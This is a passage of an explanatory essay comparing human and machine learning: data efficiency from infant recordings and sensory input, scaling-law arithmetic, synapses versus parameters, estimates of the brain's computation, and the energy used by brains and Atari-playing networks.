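| Infants' head cameras | 0.012 | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Photos with written captions | 0.916 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

The networks trained on infants' recordings barely did better than guessing. The main reason seems to be that people rarely describe what a baby is looking at. A parent may say "we'll see Grandma later" while the camera shows a spoon. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the photo captions, scores fell steadily and reached chance once every caption was wrong. But CLIP+ still scored 61.2 per cent with three quarters of the captions shuffled, so a network can learn a fair amount from data that is mostly noise if some of the words match the images well.

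Earlier researchers had more success when they trained a network on 61 hours of recordings from a single child. The network learned to associate some words with objects. Lin and colleagues use a broader test that includes grammar and samples words from the network's own training data, from rare to common. They note that questions remain about how robust and general the earlier result is.

Their experiment also leaves out much of what a child has. The networks get frames and transcripts, but they can't reach for the spoon or follow someone's gaze. A child also gets more data. By two and a half, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 11,000 hours of experience, nearly 13 times as much as the recordings. More hours might help the networks, although those that learned from captions did much better with a similar number of pictures and sentences.

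Lin and colleagues have turned the recordings into a public challenge. Entrants have to train only on the infants' videos and can't start from a pretrained network. Much better results from the same 863 hours would be good evidence that the networks' weakness is in how they learn.

### How much information reaches the eyes

Supporters of the sensory reply argue that a child isn't short of data at all, because sight alone delivers more than any text collection. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of convolutional networks, gave the best-known estimate in a 2024 talk. He took 2 million optic nerve fibres, 10 bytes a second for each, and the 16,000 hours (57.6 million seconds) that a four-year-old has been awake:

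2 × 10⁶ × 10 × 5.76 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A text collection of 10¹³ tokens at 2 bytes each is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has received about 58 times as much data. A 12-year-old, with three times as many hours, would have received about 170 times as much.

The LessWrong essay that Byrnes was answering corrects several of these numbers. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues measured the signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human eye, with about a million fibres, sends around 10 million bits a second. That is 10 bits per fibre, not 10 bytes. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, so the essay counts them as 1.2 eyes rather than two. Children are awake for about 2 × 10⁸ seconds in their first 12 years, which gives

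1.2 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

or 300 terabytes. On the other side, the largest open text collections have grown to 40 trillion tokens. Text is partly predictable, and English carries only about one bit of information per character. At four characters per token, the collection holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. The eyes are still ahead, but by 15 times instead of 170.

Even a ratio of 15 is probably too high. The calculation removes the predictable part of the text but only some of the predictable part of vision. A child who stares at the same wall for a minute, for example, learns little in the last 50 seconds. Counting the text at its full storage size of 16 bits per token lowers the ratio to about 4. Leading models also train on images, as Byrnes points out, and those should be included in the model's total.

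Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory experience by adulthood, far fewer than a leading model is trained on. A total of 100 billion over 18 years is about 280 tokens per waking second. At 4 bits per token, the retina's 12 million bits a second would be 3 million tokens, about 10,000 times as many. The retinal figure includes details such as the position of every leaf on a tree, which hardly help anyone learn to reason, while Patel assumes that a few hundred tokens can capture what matters in a scene.

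### What blind and deafblind people show

Byrnes believes that vision supplies over 99 per cent of the sensory data that reaches the brain, although he says he hasn't checked the figure carefully. Yet people who are blind from birth are about as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except at tasks that directly need sight, which suggests that intelligence doesn't depend on all this visual data. Patel makes the same argument, and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

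If Byrnes's percentage is right, a blind child receives about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by age 12, roughly a seventh of the information in the large text collection. The child would then have less data than the model by any of these measures. But according to a guess in the LessWrong essay, hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position together add about as much information as vision, which would give a blind child some 15 times as much as the text collection. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends mostly on how much information touch and movement carry, which is hard to measure.

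How well blind people learn is strong evidence against the idea that people learn fast because of the amount of data their retinas receive. It is weaker evidence against the idea that nonverbal experience helps give words their meaning, because a blind child can still pick up a cup, drop it and hear what happens. The child may learn most of what a sighted child knows about cups from far less data.

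Deafblind people have fewer such substitutes. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, began to learn words at six when her teacher spelled them into her palm, and later earned a university degree. Touch, smell and movement were evidently enough for her, though she had been able to see and hear for her first year and a half. Cleaner cases are rare because many conditions that leave a baby both deaf and blind also affect the brain. Keller made little progress with language until someone taught her words in a form she could perceive, so a modest amount of language may matter more than a large amount of other sensory input.

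### Whether a larger network needs less data

Another common reply is that the brain learns from fewer words simply because it is bigger. If each of its 10¹⁴ synapses counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times the size of a leading language model, which Patel roughly puts at 5 trillion parameters. Larger models do learn more from the same text, and there is a formula for how much.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a scaling law to the results:

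L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. The law is usually called the Chinchilla law, after a model that the group trained using it.

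Two years later, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found mistakes in the fit. They reconstructed the original data for *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and estimated the constants again. Epoch AI, the research institute where they worked, gives the corrected law as

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The law makes it possible to work out how much data extra parameters can save. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a fixed amount of computation fixes the product of N and D. With 1 per cent more parameters and 1 per cent less data, the parameter term falls by about α per cent and the data term rises by about β per cent. At the best split, the two changes cancel out:

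α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

At that point, the parameter term is β/α times the data term, so together they come to (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. A smaller amount of data, D′, then gives the same loss if

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

and solving this for the ratio gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This limit is about 7 with the corrected constants (2.052^2.734) and about 8.5 with the original ones. Growing from 5 trillion parameters to the brain's 100 trillion would cut the data by a factor of about 4. Patel puts the limit at roughly 10 and concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether", since they need thousands to millions of times less data.

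But the limit of 7 or 8.5 applies only to a model with the best split between parameters and data. Companies often train small models on far more text than that, because a small model is cheaper to run. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion parameters and saw 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, when the best split is about 20. With the corrected constants, its parameter term is 0.173 and its data term only 0.032. Most of its avoidable loss comes from being small, so a larger network could reach the same loss with much less text:

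((0.173 + 0.032) / 0.032)^2.734 ≈ 166

This result depends heavily on the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues' paper rounds the two exponents to two decimals, and Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values in comments in the paper's source file.

| Constants | α | β | Data saved, best split | Data saved, 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times | 55 times |
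| Original, precise | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times | 78 times |
| Corrected | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times | 166 times |

Patel's claim that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result is therefore right for the best split but misleading for small models that have seen a lot of text. Size could explain much of the gap between such a model and a person, but not all of it. Dividing 15 trillion tokens by 166 leaves about 90 billion, which is still 450 times the 200 million words an adult has heard and read.

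### Why the formula can't settle the question

All these calculations use the law far outside the range where anyone has tested it. Hoffmann and colleagues' models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The brain has over 6,000 times as many synapses as the largest of those models had parameters, and a child hears about a fortieth as much language as the smallest training set contained.

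The law becomes less accurate even over much shorter extrapolations. In the tests in *Skaling* (2026), its errors were about three to seven times as large for models far outside the fitted range as for models inside it. The law could therefore be badly wrong, in either direction, about a network with 10¹⁴ parameters trained on a hundred million words.

A very large network might also learn in a way that the fitted models couldn't. A 70-year life lasts about 2.2 billion seconds, so the brain has roughly 45,000 synapses for each second of it, whereas the small Llama model has one parameter for every 1,900 tokens. A learner with the brain's capacity can store a single event and use it years later. The fitted models had far less capacity relative to their data and mostly had to compress it.

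The law also describes only networks trained on each text about once, so another training method might get more from the same text.

Finally, the loss measures skill at predicting the next token, and even the language models of 2022 were better at that than people are. A person who reasons well but predicts web text poorly would have a high loss, so we can't use the law, which relates data to loss, to estimate how much data it takes to think like a person.

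### Spending computation to save data

AI companies have had little reason to economise on text, because adding new text has usually been cheaper than learning more from the old. That is changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3 per cent while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples. The paper examines how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. It uses 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, which is close to the number a teenager has heard.

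Training repeatedly on the same text helped at first, but after too many passes the model overfitted, memorizing the text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. Bigger networks also overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters performed worse than one with 600 million.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, so that only patterns that keep recurring leave a lasting mark. The large networks needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that setting, bigger networks were always better, and the loss followed

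L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions. The exponent is 1.02, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had found 0.34, so extra parameters help much faster when the training suits a small amount of data. The loss still can't fall below 3.43 however large the network gets.

Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions did better. Three networks of 300 million parameters beat the 3.43 that a single network of unlimited size could reach, and after some tuning, the estimated limit as more networks were added was 3.27. Five separate copies of the game-playing program BBF likewise beat a single wider network on Atari. Kim and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because each network happens to pick up different features of the data.

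Kim and colleagues estimate that large groups of large networks could match the standard method with 5.17 times less data. This figure is a projection for unlimited computation, but some of the gain is available in practice. They trained a single network of 300 million parameters to imitate a group of eight networks, and it kept 83 per cent of the group's advantage.

By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a text of 200 million tokens suits a network of 10 million parameters, which takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations to train. Training a network of 300 million parameters for 16 passes over the same text takes about 480 times as many operations as training the smaller network, and training eight of these larger networks takes about 3,800 times as many.

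Kim and colleagues measured a larger saving when they continued training a pretrained model on mathematics. A group of models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed the standard method on all 73 billion. The researchers report this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but the figure excludes the pretraining data, so it resembles the savings from pretraining in games.

In 2025, Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which uses computation to write new training text. They find pairs of related documents in a collection and train a model to write one from the other. The model then writes new documents based on the whole collection, and a final model trains on these and the originals. Ordinary training treats each document separately, so it misses what related documents have in common, such as the same idea in a textbook and in a news story. In tests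 on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, the method achieved up to about 60 per cent of the improvement in question-answering that 20 times as much original text would have given.

These savings are real but small next to a gap of at least 75,000 times. They also rely on heavy repetition or on text the model generates itself, so Byrnes's objection to replay in game-playing programs applies to them too.

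A model can sometimes learn from less data without using more computation. In 2026, Lee and colleagues first trained a language model on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a simple rule. Each sequence followed a different random rule, which the model had to infer to predict what came next. After only 160 million tokens of these patterns, the model learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. The patterns contain no words, yet this preparation worked better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the network's attention layers, which control what information it draws from earlier in a sequence. The model had apparently learned a general way of inferring the rule behind a sequence, using artificial data that takes almost no computation to generate.

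## Synapses, parameters and the brain's operations per second

Researchers comparing the size of the brain with that of a neural network usually count each synapse as one parameter. The result depends on how many synapses the brain has and on whether a synapse does the same job as a parameter. This comparison doesn't measure the brain's operations per second, which researchers have to estimate in other ways.

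### Neurons and synapses

In 2009, Frederico Azevedo and colleagues estimated that an adult man's brain has 86 billion neurons, give or take 8 billion. They dissolved brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counted the neuronal nuclei in samples. About 69 billion of the neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement and makes up a tenth of the brain's mass. Most of these are tiny granule cells with about four inputs each, so the cerebellum probably has a much smaller share of the brain's synapses than of its neurons.

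Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. Most of the estimates collected in Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) put the average at 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in total. The usual figure of 10¹⁴ is at the low end of that range.

A honey bee has only about a million neurons and roughly a billion synapses, yet it can find its way home from flowers several kilometres away and then show other bees where the flowers are by dancing. A mouse has about 70 million neurons. If each has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, as in people, the mouse has 70 to 700 billion synapses in total.

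The companies that make the leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes, so the largest numbers for language models in the table are a rumour and a guess.

| Brain or network | Synapses or parameters |
|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 3 million |
| Honey bee | about 1 billion |
| Mouse | 70 to 700 billion |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (2024) | 405 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion |
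| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1.8 trillion (rumour) |
| A leading closed model | 5 trillion (Patel's guess) |
| Human | 100 to 1,000 trillion |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use only a small part of their networks for each token, 37 billion and 32 billion parameters respectively. Similarly, only a small fraction of the brain's neurons fire at any moment.

By this count, Kimi K2 is larger than a mouse's brain. It can write computer programs, but it can't run across a cluttered room or escape from a cat, as a mouse can. Brains and networks learn such different things that we can't rank their abilities by number of connections.

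### What a synapse stores

A parameter is a number, so one way to compare it with a synapse is to measure how precisely a synapse can hold a value. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues did this in a tiny piece of tissue from a rat's hippocampus. Occasionally, one neuron's output fibre forms two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. The two synapses receive the same signals, so they should end up equally strong, and any difference shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength.

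Bartol and colleagues used the size of a synapse as a stand-in for its strength. The paired synapses were nearly the same size, although sizes across the whole sample varied about 60-fold. That range has room for about 26 sizes that can be told apart, and

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits

The estimate rests on a small number of pairs. In 2018, some of the same researchers found 2.7 bits in another part of the hippocampus, and 3.7 bits half an hour after strong stimulation. In 2024, a new analysis of synapses from the original region gave 4.1 to 4.6 bits. Carlsmith cites evidence that some synapses have only two distinguishable strengths, which would be one bit.

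Networks usually store each parameter in 16 bits, but they learn fewer bits of information than that per parameter. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random strings, which a model can only memorize, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. A synapse therefore seems to store about as much information as a parameter.

However, a synapse also records which two neurons it connects. Picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, far more than storing the synapse's strength takes. The real number is lower because most connections are local. It's also unclear how much of the wiring depends on learning. In most artificial networks, the designer fixes the wiring before training, and training changes only the weights. If people learn partly by growing new synapses in useful places, a synapse may be worth several parameters.

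Weight sharing shifts the comparison the other way. A convolutional network reuses its filters across an image, but each patch of the brain's visual cortex needs its own neurons and synapses to detect edges in its part of the scene. EfficientZero's first layer does about 8 million multiplications with 3,456 weights, and a brain would need a separate synapse for each multiplication. Giving every multiplication in DQN its own parameter would raise its parameter count from 1.7 million to 9.3 million.

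The brain also seems to use many neurons to represent the same information. Carlsmith cites research in which the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons varied in only about ten independent ways. Single neurons are noisy, so the brain may have to average many of them to get a reliable signal, whereas a computer can store a value once.

These considerations could easily change the number of parameters equivalent to one synapse by a factor of ten or more in either direction. EfficientZero would still be far smaller than a brain, but a language model with trillions of parameters could be anywhere from hundreds of times smaller than the brain to about the same size.

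### How hard it is to imitate one neuron

A neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, performs a more complex computation than an artificial neuron, which adds up weighted inputs. The cortical neuron receives thousands of inputs along branches called dendrites, and inputs that arrive close together can strengthen one another. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured this complexity in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* by finding how large a network had to be to imitate one neuron.

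The researchers used a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron in the rat cortex. They fed random spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send when they fire, into its simulated synapses. They then trained networks to predict the cell's voltage and spikes from the same inputs, one millisecond at a time.

As a check, they first tried a textbook neuron that adds up its inputs, with the total slowly decaying, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly. Imitating the simulated pyramidal cell took seven layers of 128 units each. This network accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage. Given a millisecond with a spike and one without, it assigned a higher spike probability to the one with the spike 99 per cent of the time.

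The version published in 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, a page from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, says one real neuron is equivalent to 600 to 900 artificial ones. Most of the complexity comes from NMDA receptors, channels that let current in only when the surrounding stretch of dendrite is already active. Without them, one hidden layer was enough. Human neurons may be even harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size imitated simulated human cells less accurately than they imitated rat cells.

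Carlsmith estimates that network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons did as much useful work, the brain would perform about 10²¹ FLOP/s, far more than estimates based on its synapse count.

But a system can be hard to imitate without doing much useful computation. A network that predicted the path of a falling leaf, millisecond by millisecond, would also have to be large, although the leaf isn't computing anything. Beniaguev and colleagues trained their network to reproduce all of the cell's behaviour, whether or not it matters to the rest of the brain. The number of units needed also depends on which system is imitating the other. Many real neurons would probably be needed to multiply two 16-bit numbers exactly, which an artificial neuron does for every input.

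The random inputs may also bring out behaviour that rarely occurs in a living animal. In a 2018 study included in Carlsmith's survey, Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues gave a simulated pyramidal cell more realistic inputs. A model that added up the inputs and applied one nonlinear function predicted the cell's voltage with over 90 per cent accuracy. Ujfalussy's team used a cell from a different layer of the cortex, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

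A more direct way to measure useful work is to give the neuron a task. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) trained a similar simulated cell to sort up to 2,000 input patterns into two groups. It did about as well as a single artificial neuron. The cell could probably do better, because they used a learning rule designed for artificial neurons, which may not make good use of the dendrites. So far, though, there is much better evidence that a cortical neuron is complicated than that the brain needs most of that complexity. ELSC describes the complexity as "potential" and leaves the question of how much of it the brain uses to future work.

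### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to know when AI might match people. His background is in philosophy rather than neuroscience, and he consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task a human brain can do.

That is different from asking for the smallest number that would work. Carlsmith compares the approach to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

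He relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to model the signals between neurons. It starts with the number of spikes that reach synapses each second:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵

Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire much more often, up to 100 times a second in some estimates. But recordings tend to pick up the most active neurons. Spikes also use a lot of energy, which limits how often neurons can fire. In 2003, Peter Lennie calculated that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. A rate of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

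The next step is to decide how much arithmetic each spike at a synapse requires. At the simplest, the spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 operations. One researcher had estimated that it takes 40 to describe how the current at a synapse rises and fades, and Carlsmith added a margin for anything he had missed. Multiplying by 1 to 100 gives

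10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Values near the middle of each range give 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 operations per spike, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for determining when it fires, which for 10¹¹ neurons again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of this range would be enough to update the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of the currents through a neuron's membrane, 10,000 times a second. He thinks learning probably fits into the same range, and that slower or rarer kinds of signalling in the brain add little. All these figures are rough, and he admits that his choices of "low" and "high" aren't principled.

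The result depends heavily on counting operations only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one operation per update.

Counting parts can also give far too high an estimate. Carlsmith applies the same approach to a V100, a 2017 graphics chip with about 20 billion transistors that can each switch a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one operation per switch and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ it can actually do. Neurons may likewise be the wrong level of detail for estimating the brain's computation, though nobody knows how large the error would be.

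Carlsmith therefore looked at three other methods. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up. For the retina, the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed a million output cells, 100 calculations to detect an edge or a movement, and ten detections a second for each cell:

10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations per second

The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's estimate for the retina by this factor gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the whole brain. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating where a moving object will be. Neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells use many more operations, and scaling up from their operation counts gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ per second for the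 brain.

Another estimate is based on the visual cortex. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories needs about 10⁹ operations per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second. Carlsmith assumes in his middle case that full human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that the task uses between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain. Dividing 10¹² by those shares gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He describes these assumptions as "very made-up".

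The limit method uses Landauer's principle, the physical law that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. A perfectly efficient computer with the brain's power supply could therefore do at most about 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased 8 bits. The brain could in theory exceed this figure, because it is possible to compute while erasing hardly any bits. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked were still confident that the brain falls far below it.

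The communication method compares signal traffic in brains and computers. The research group AI Impacts used a benchmark that measures how fast a supercomputer can follow links in a large network. It counted each spike at a synapse as following one link, then converted the brain's rate to FLOP/s using the ratio for leading supercomputers, which had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link followed per second. The AI researcher Paul Christiano also compared communication capacity, but concluded that the brain is no better than a single V100. Carlsmith hadn't checked either estimate.

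| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes and synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Retina, Moravec's estimate | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Retina, neural networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional | Visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | Energy needed to erase bits | at most about 10²¹ |
| Communication | AI Impacts | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
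| Communication | Christiano | 10¹⁴ or less |

In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He finds the arguments for numbers below his range stronger than those for numbers above it, but warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what AGI needs, and modestly lowers Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate.

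The methods in the table offer less independent support for 10¹⁵ than they may appear to, because most depend on assumptions that could shift the result by a factor of 100 or more. A much higher number such as 10²¹ would be right only if most of the detail inside neurons mattered, and there is little evidence so far that it does.

### Storing compared with computing

Even if Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's arithmetic, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is enough, a computer that fast may not have enough memory. An H100, a graphics chip released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second and has 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, the combined memory of 1,250 H100s.

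The brain does few operations per synapse because most synapses are inactive most of the time. With the middle values above, it does about three operations per synapse each second. DQN does about 170 operations per parameter each second because it reuses its filters across the screen and makes 15 decisions a second.

A computer can sometimes save memory by doing more arithmetic. Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation whose synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes to store. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the wiring at every time step.

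### A lifetime of computation

Thirty years last about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain's total by the age of 30 is therefore

10¹⁵ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

Stopping at age 18 gives 6 × 10²³ operations, so the choice of age hardly matters compared with the uncertainty about the brain's speed. The table compares the total with the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

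| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in 30 years | Compared with training Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 4,000 times less |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 40 times less |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2.5 times more |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 25,000 times more |

Within Carlsmith's main range alone, the lifetime total varies by a factor of 10,000, so it's unclear whether a 30-year-old has used more or less computation than a large language model from 2024. Some forecasters still use the lifetime total as a guide to the training compute that general intelligence would need.

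The comparison is also uneven. A brain learns and acts at the same time, so its lifetime total includes the computation used for acting, which training compute leaves out. On the other hand, the lifetime total doesn't include evolution.

On the central estimate, people might need less text partly because the brain does more computation per word. By 18, a person has heard or read about 200 million words, and their brain has used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3 × 10¹⁵ per word. Training Llama 3.1 used about 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP per token, roughly a thousand times less. The real difference is smaller, because most of what the brain does has nothing to do with language, but the brain can evidently still do much more computation on each sentence than a language model does in training. Using more computation on a fixed text also reduced the amount of data that Kim and colleagues' networks needed.

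### Ten bits per second

The debate about how much the brain computes also includes a very different figure. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, this is the rate at which a person selects one outcome of a task from all the possible ones.

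A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters per word. English carries about one bit per character, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count because it doesn't change the text.

Memory gives a similar figure. A champion at solving the Rubik's Cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, and identifying one of them takes 65 bits, so the champion takes in about 12 bits a second.

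These rates are tiny compared with those inside the nervous system. Each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. According to *Information processing in living systems* (2014), a single spike can carry up to about ten bits if its timing is precise to a few milliseconds, so in principle one neuron firing once a second could carry information as fast as a typist produces it.

One objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the body does. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued in 2025 that the brain must also control movement continuously and correct for disturbances, mostly without the person noticing. A typist keeps her balance and positions every finger, but only the letters count towards the 10 bits.

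Any single figure for human behaviour also depends on which differences count as part of the outcome. The force of each keystroke matters in piano playing, where the right notes at the wrong volume make a worse performance, but not in typing. The figure of 10 bits is more convincing for tasks like typing, where the goal is clear, than for life in general.

The brain may need a lot of storage and computation even to type at 10 bits a second. Each character carries only about one bit because English is predictable, and a reader or typist can use that predictability only after learning a great deal of English.

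The rate of output is an even worse guide to computation. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes before choosing one of about 30 legal moves outputs at most 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. In Pong, DQN chooses among six moves 15 times a second, so it outputs up to 39 bits per second. Yet it needs only about 300 million FLOP/s, less than a three-millionth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

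## Energy use of brains and networks

Estimates of the brain's operations per second span a factor of 10,000, but its power use is much less uncertain. An adult brain needs about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. In an hour, it uses 20 watt-hours (Wh). A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on electricity bills, is 1,000 Wh.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, lists 700 watts for an H100 graphics chip, 35 times the brain's 20 watts. Researchers often cite the brain's power as evidence that it computes more efficiently than machines. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, for example, compares it with the more than 1,000 megawatt-hours used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. But watts measure the rate of energy use, so comparing them with a total in megawatt-hours means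 little without specifying how long the brain runs. At 20 watts, one brain would take about 5,700 years to use 1,000 megawatt-hours.

### Where the 20 watts go

The brain makes up 2 per cent of an adult's weight but accounts for 20 per cent of the body's resting energy use. In early childhood its share can reach half. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the brain uses this energy. In grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses, signalling uses about 70 per cent of the energy, including 49 per cent for transmission at synapses and 9 per cent for spikes. Another 20 per cent keeps neurons at their resting voltage, ready to fire, and about 11 per cent is used for general upkeep. In white matter, which consists mainly of long-distance fibres, signalling uses only 18 per cent.

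A demanding task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5 per cent, or one watt. Thinking uses more than that extra watt, because a resting brain also drifts through memories and plans while it regulates the body. Jordan Theriault, a neuroscientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), speculates that the brain uses most of its baseline energy to predict what will happen next.

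Signalling includes both computing what to send and sending it. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) estimates that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The rest of the brain's 20 watts goes to other parts of the brain, to upkeep, and to heat lost when cells turn glucose into ATP, the molecule that powers them. These numbers depend on what counts as computation and are far from settled. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at just over 20 times as much.

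### Learning one Atari game

During two hours of practice, the human tester's brain used about 40 Wh. Ye and colleagues trained EfficientZero for seven hours on four graphics cards, which makes 28 card-hours. If each card drew 300 watts, the rated power of a V100, the cards used

28 × 300 = 8,400 Wh

or 8.4 kWh, 210 times as much as the brain.

Cards typically draw only 60 to 80 per cent of their rated power, according to *Position*, which would lower the figure to between 5 and 6.7 kWh. But the figure leaves out the rest of the computer. *Bigger, Better, Faster* found that EfficientZero took 8.5 hours and about 512 processor cores. Eight 64-core server processors, at an assumed 250 watts each, would add 2 kilowatts if all were busy. That would bring the total to about 27 kWh, nearly 700 times the brain's.

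BBF used far less energy than EfficientZero. It ran for ten hours on half an A100, which has a rated power of 400 watts, so its share of the card's energy was at most 2 kWh, or 50 times the brain's energy. Much of EfficientZero's high energy use therefore comes from its program rather than from running on graphics cards.

The comparison also leaves out the tester's decades of earlier experience and the years of experiments that led to EfficientZero's design. The tester's brain used 40 Wh in total over the two hours, but only about 2 Wh of that went to the extra effort of playing. Two hours may also be more practice than necessary. If 15 minutes is enough, as it was on most of the games that Tsividis and colleagues studied, the brain uses only 5 Wh.

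### Growing up and training a language model

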